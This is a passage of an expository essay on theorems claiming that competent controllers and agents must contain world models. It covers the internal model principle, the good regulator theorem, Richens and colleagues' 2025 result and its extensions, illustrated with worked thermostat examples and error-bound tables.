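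The paper considers the objection that a person could use the rock to predict the waves. It answers that the person would need a way to identify the groups without looking at the waves, and that a complete list would be infinitely long because the clock never repeats a state. This answer is not fully convincing for alternating waves, because someone who could convert the radioactivity into a count of waves would only have to check whether the count was odd or even. The answer is stronger for complicated environments, where the groups might have nothing simple in common. In both cases, the rock still does not use the match for anything.

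According to the paper, a genuine model must make predictions that an agent or controller can use, and perhaps also be able to run without input from the thing it models. The thermostat's integrator does well by this standard. If someone replaces the thermometer's reading with a constant zero after the room has settled, the integrator keeps its stored value and continues to cancel a constant draught. A proportional controller stops pushing in this test, and the room drifts to d. The open-loop network fails a similar test, because when someone disconnects the outdoor sensor, the network's push no longer follows the draught.

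Wonham's theorem also assumes that everything is deterministic. If the draught changed sign at random, with equal chances at each step, no autonomous controller could match it for long. A controller would have to keep taking measurements, and the theorem would no longer apply. This seriously limits how far the principle extends to agents that act under uncertainty.

Baltieri and colleagues question a different assumption, that each settled state of the exosystem goes with exactly one state of the whole system. They find it hard to motivate in practice. It would fail, for example, if the controller had a status light that stepped through three colours and affected nothing else. Each state of the draught could then occur with any of the three colours, although the controller would still contain the same copy of the draught's rule.

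Without this assumption, they prove that the autonomous controller is a simplified version of the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. They regard this theorem as the stronger result because it assumes less. They define a model as a mapping from a system to a simpler one that preserves how the states change. They stress that this mapping is part of an outside description of the systems and need not be a mechanism inside the controller. They also acknowledge that the definition allows trivial models, which provide no information about the rest of the system.

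Their main result connects the principle with Bayesian filtering, in which a system holds beliefs about a hidden state and revises them as observations arrive. They use sets of possible states instead of probabilities, so each controller state can stand for the belief that the whole system is in one of the states that map to it. In the example of the alternating draught, m = 1 stands for the belief that the draught is now 1, and the change to m = −1 stands for the prediction that it will be −1 at the next step.

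Every internal model of Wonham's kind has an interpretation like this, but Baltieri and colleagues call it a simplistic case of filtering because the observations never meaningfully affect the beliefs. On target, the controller in the example always reads a deviation of zero, as its belief already implies. The controller comes closest to learning from evidence earlier, when a reading of x = 2 makes it keep m unchanged and so synchronise with the draught. The system is still off target then, and the interpretation does not cover that stage.

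## What competence alone implies about a world model

The theorems of Wonham and Sontag apply only to systems that respond to errors or disturbances in particular ways. Other theorems assume only that a system performs well, so they could apply to trained networks that the control-theory results do not cover. They also bear directly on step 4 of the comparison, which concludes that a system needs no model once some error is tolerable.

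### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem is weaker than the title. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (how unpredictable the outcome is) must have a deterministic policy. The "model" is just this policy, which assigns an action to each state of the system.

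Suppose that a regulator sees a draught d, which is either 1 or −1, and chooses u, and that the outcome is d + u. The rule u = −d keeps the outcome at zero by always opposing the draught. In a sealed room, where the outcome is simply u, the constant rule u = 0 does equally well, and it also counts as a model of the draught even though it ignores it. The rule u = 5 counts too, because it keeps the room exactly five degrees too warm, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable.

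The online essay *Selection Theorems* groups this theorem with other results about the kinds of agents that evolution, training or markets will favour. It warns that the existing results have holes. Its author has published a repaired version of this theorem, called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

### Goals of depth n

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind derive a more substantial model from a more demanding kind of competence. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s' with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these transition probabilities, with bounded error.

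The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has depth n, and "or" can join several sequences into one composite goal. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. Which option is better depends on how likely each is to succeed.

The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy succeeds at a goal 40% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 36% of the time.

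### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that when the room is cold, a minute of heating brings it to its target with an unknown probability P. To find P, offer the agent this either-or goal:

- heat first, and then have at most r successes in N trials of heating a cold room; or
- wait first, and then have more than r successes in N such trials.

The agent's first action commits it to one branch. Between trials it lets the room get cold again. The number of successes X follows a binomial distribution, so the best achievable chances for the two branches are the probabilities that X ≤ r and that X > r.

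As r rises from zero, the first branch becomes more likely. If P = 0.3 and N = 10, its probability is 38% at r = 2 and 65% at r = 3. An optimal agent therefore switches from waiting to heating at r = 3, so the estimate of P is 3/10, which is correct.

An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place only where the two branches have similar chances. In this example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must still switch at r = 3, because a 38% chance is less than 90% of the alternative's 62%. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at r = 2, 3 or 4.

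Each trial adds two steps to the goal, and the first action adds one, so N trials make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Applying a standard inequality to the binomial distribution, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, this gives the following bounds.

| Depth of goals | Trials | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
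| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The bound of 0.71 is uninformative, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success on goals of depth 1,001 determines P as accurately as one that achieves nine-tenths on goals of depth 101.

This is a problem for step 4. The agent's failure rate can be far from zero, and its policy still determines a model.

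An agent's world model may leave out rare events. If a transition has probability P = 0.01, an optimal agent facing 50 trials prefers "no successes" to "at least one", because the chance of no successes is 61%. It would make the same choice if P were zero. Agents with limited horizons therefore need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in a given state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The extraction method used only the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

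| Maximum goal depth in the queries | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper queries hardly helped with the least experienced agents, whose limited knowledge held back the results. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

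However, these agents planned their actions with an explicit model learned from the random behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour when the agent has one, but it does not test whether a network trained without an explicit model develops one.

### Myopic agents and high gain

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that a better proof would not fix this. The theorem covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their first action must achieve at the next step. Even an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limits on any transition probability.

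The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are. In the heating example, an agent's choice to heat a cold room shows at most that heating is no worse than waiting, and both could have the same success rate, whether 1% or 99%.

Similarly, a high-gain regulator with the rule u = −kx has one immediate target, and it needs only to push hard enough in the right direction. Even if it holds the room near that target for years, that does not make it competent at many goals.

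A thermostat with an adjustable target is a harder case, because it achieves infinitely many goals without a model of the room or the draught. With u = k(g − x), the original thermostat plant settles within |d − g|/(1 + k) of any target g, so a gain of k = 99 brings the room within 0.02 of every target between −1 and 1, for any constant draught d in the same range. The controller can also reach a series of targets in order.

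The theorem does not apply to the feedback controller because the controller cannot take an either-or goal as input. Its formula does not compare the chance of reaching one target with the chance of reaching another. The theorem derives a world model from an agent's choices between uncertain alternatives, so handling many targets is not enough.

### Training, goals and feedback

The theorem changes how much the three differences between gain and heuristics matter. How the policy was set is no longer relevant, because the theorem applies equally to a network trained on fixed data, a network trained in the loop and a program written by hand, as long as each achieves the stated failure rate.

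Requiring competence over many goals raises the problem of unspecified data distributions again. The failure rate is a worst-case figure for a whole class of goals, so a good average on familiar tasks does not establish it. The taxi models trained on shortest routes had excellent averages but failed when forced to take detours.

The proof needs only a small part of this class. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 transitions to estimate, and 50 trials allow 51 values of r for each. That makes about 100,000 either-or goals, a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth. But nobody has shown that ordinary training makes a network competent at all of these either-or goals.

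Feedback cannot replace the model here, even though the policy sees the state before every action, because the agent makes the informative choice with its first action. If the agent heats first when it should have waited, no later measurement can move it to the other branch. High gain works on the thermostat because a later push can correct the effects of a wrong one.

### Distribution shifts and causes

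In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result: an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, including which variables influence which. The 2025 theorem varies the goals instead of the environment.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that a window opens and the reading on a draught sensor rises within the same time step. Transition probabilities can capture that the two events occur together without showing which causes the other. An agent that pursues goals in this fixed environment needs only those probabilities. But if someone tampers with the sensor, an agent that has to adapt must also know that forcing the reading down will not close the window.

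### Average regret and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret and allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose one branch of an either-or goal has an 80% chance of success and the other has 20%. An agent that picks the wrong branch with probability w succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is a regret of 0.75w relative to the best choice. An average regret of 0.03 on such goals means the agent picks the wrong branch 4% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, always picking the wrong branch gives a regret of only about 0.04, so low regret on these goals reveals little about whether the agent can tell which branch is better.

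Nayebi uses this relation to derive a bound on the average error of the recovered model. With 1,000 trials and an average regret of 0.01, one choice of the bound's free parameter gives about 0.07, excluding a small term proportional to 1/N. About 0.015 of this comes from the regret and would remain no matter how many trials were run. Average competence is easier to measure than worst-case competence, but it gives a less complete guarantee.

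Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose the thermometer shows the target temperature and the agent must bet on whether the room will be too warm a minute after the heater and cooler are switched off. If the agent has been cooling the room against a warm draught, the chance is 90%. If it has been heating the room against a cold one, the chance is 10%. An agent that sees only the current reading must bet the same way in both cases. It wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembers can win 90%, so the memoryless agent has a regret of 44%. An agent with much lower regret on such bets must distinguish between the two histories.

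A proportional controller has no such memory, and it can regulate well without it because its task doesn't require bets. Nayebi's tasks are explicitly predictions, which the agent reports through an output that does not affect the environment. This makes the conclusion less surprising, since low regret on prediction tasks already comes close to having a predictive model. The bets must also have varied answers, or the good regulator problem recurs. If the room nearly always ended up too warm, an agent could have low regret by always betting "too warm".

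Even when an agent bets perfectly, a bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the agent treats its chance as above or below one half. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance can reveal the probability that the agent's choices imply.

A recovered model of this kind still can't be used to answer every question about causes. Suppose the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever of two actions the agent takes. In one version of the environment, a hidden coin sets the state directly. In another, one of the actions reverses the coin's result. If the agent had taken the other action on a particular occasion, the next state would have been the same in the first version but different in the second. No level of competence at the either-or goals can distinguish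 the two versions, because their transition probabilities are identical.

### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the worst-case theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two branches achieves at least half of the best possible success, yet its choices contain no information about the environment. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 trials, the extension raises the bound from 0.07 to 0.12.

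The same paper reduces the demand on the agent by using goals that combine only two sequences instead of many. An example is "three successes in a row or ten failures in a row". For deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error then falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

Cifuentes then shows that the theorem for random policies still holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because these goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually try heating in a cold room 50 times, so it can achieve the goal without ever knowing when the room is cold. Only its first action requires any knowledge of P.

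This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals are defined only by what the agent observes, and every observation is the same, an optimal agent needs to know nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Nayebi uses bets about observations and finds that low regret does not generally reveal hidden dynamics. The two results are compatible because they require competence at different things.

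### No imperfect agent is competent at every depth

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the universal competence assumed by Richens and colleagues is unattainable. Suppose an agent achieves 99% of the best possible success on some goal, and a longer goal requires it to achieve that goal N times, returning to the starting state each time. On the longer goal, it achieves at most 0.99^N of the best possible success. Its failure rate therefore exceeds 0.1 after 11 repetitions and 0.9 after 230, and no bound below 1 holds at every depth.

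The proof covers only deterministic policies that ignore the past and are not already optimal, and the original theorem still holds at any fixed depth. But the proof rules out getting an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent by using ever longer goals. If the agent loses 1% of the best possible success at every step of a goal, then 1 − δ = 0.99^n. For P = 0.5, the bound falls to a minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100, then rises to 0.39 at a depth of 501.

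Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 trials, their bound is 0.04 instead of 0.07. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. When its task depended on transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

The certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent's choices. It is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning about an unknown environment. This requirement also makes the guarantee less impressive, because a transition passes only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply.

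### Encoded models and used models

The main objection to all these results is that a lookup table could satisfy them. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table could store the best first action for each of the roughly 100,000 either-or goals from one starting state. An agent using this table could move at random after the first action, as in Cifuentes's proof, and still be optimal on all of those goals. Its choices would determine all 2,000 transition probabilities to within about 0.02, but no part of it would predict the next state.

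The table contains a world model by the standard of these theorems, but not by the standard of *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, which requires predictions that the agent can use. The same is true of a network that handles the goals with many heuristics. The theorems show that the policy encodes information about the environment, but they don't identify the mechanism that produces its choices.

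Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves that the model exists in the policy, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Their main claim is that anyone who has such a policy can calculate the transition probabilities from it, so learning the policy is at least as hard as learning the model. Someone who fills in the table must get that information from somewhere, much as an engineer may need a model of the plant to calculate a gain.

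They also distinguish their result from weaker ones, such as classical theorems about rational choice, which can assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Those beliefs need not be true, whereas their own method recovers the environment's actual probabilities. Their method is also the same for every agent and environment, unlike the grouping of the rock's states in the previous section, which someone could do only after looking at the waves. The table's match with the environment is therefore more than an artefact of how an observer reads it, even if the match is never used to predict anything.

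Size is another reason to doubt that a capable network is just a table. The table above covers only the goals that the proof needs. The same environment has 100 state-action pairs, and each step of a goal can specify any set of them. There are therefore at least 2^1,100 goals of depth 11, or about 10^331, without counting those that join sequences with "or". No physical table could store an answer for each, so a network that was competent at all of them would have to compute its answers from something much smaller.

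A list of transition probabilities can compress the answers by replacing the 51 stored choices for each transition with one number, the point at which the choice switches. This makes it more plausible that a network uses a world model, but does not prove it, since general heuristics might also compress the answers. A real network may also be competent only at a set of goals small enough for heuristics to cover.

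Evidence about mechanism has to come from inside the network. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activity determines its policy, so any model encoded in the policy must also be encoded in the activity. Researchers can change that activity and see whether the network acts as if the world had changed, as they did with OthelloGPT's representation of the board. Richens and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning, because they think that assuming an agent will respond consistently to such changes amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model.

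Changing the environment would also help separate the two cases. Suppose the heater weakens and its chance of warming a cold room falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With 50 trials, the right point to switch moves from r = 25 to r = 15, so ten entries in the table become wrong, along with the answers for many other goals that involve the heater. An agent that plans with a model could correct all of these by changing one number. The theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change, so it can't be used to predict which kind of agent a competent network will be.
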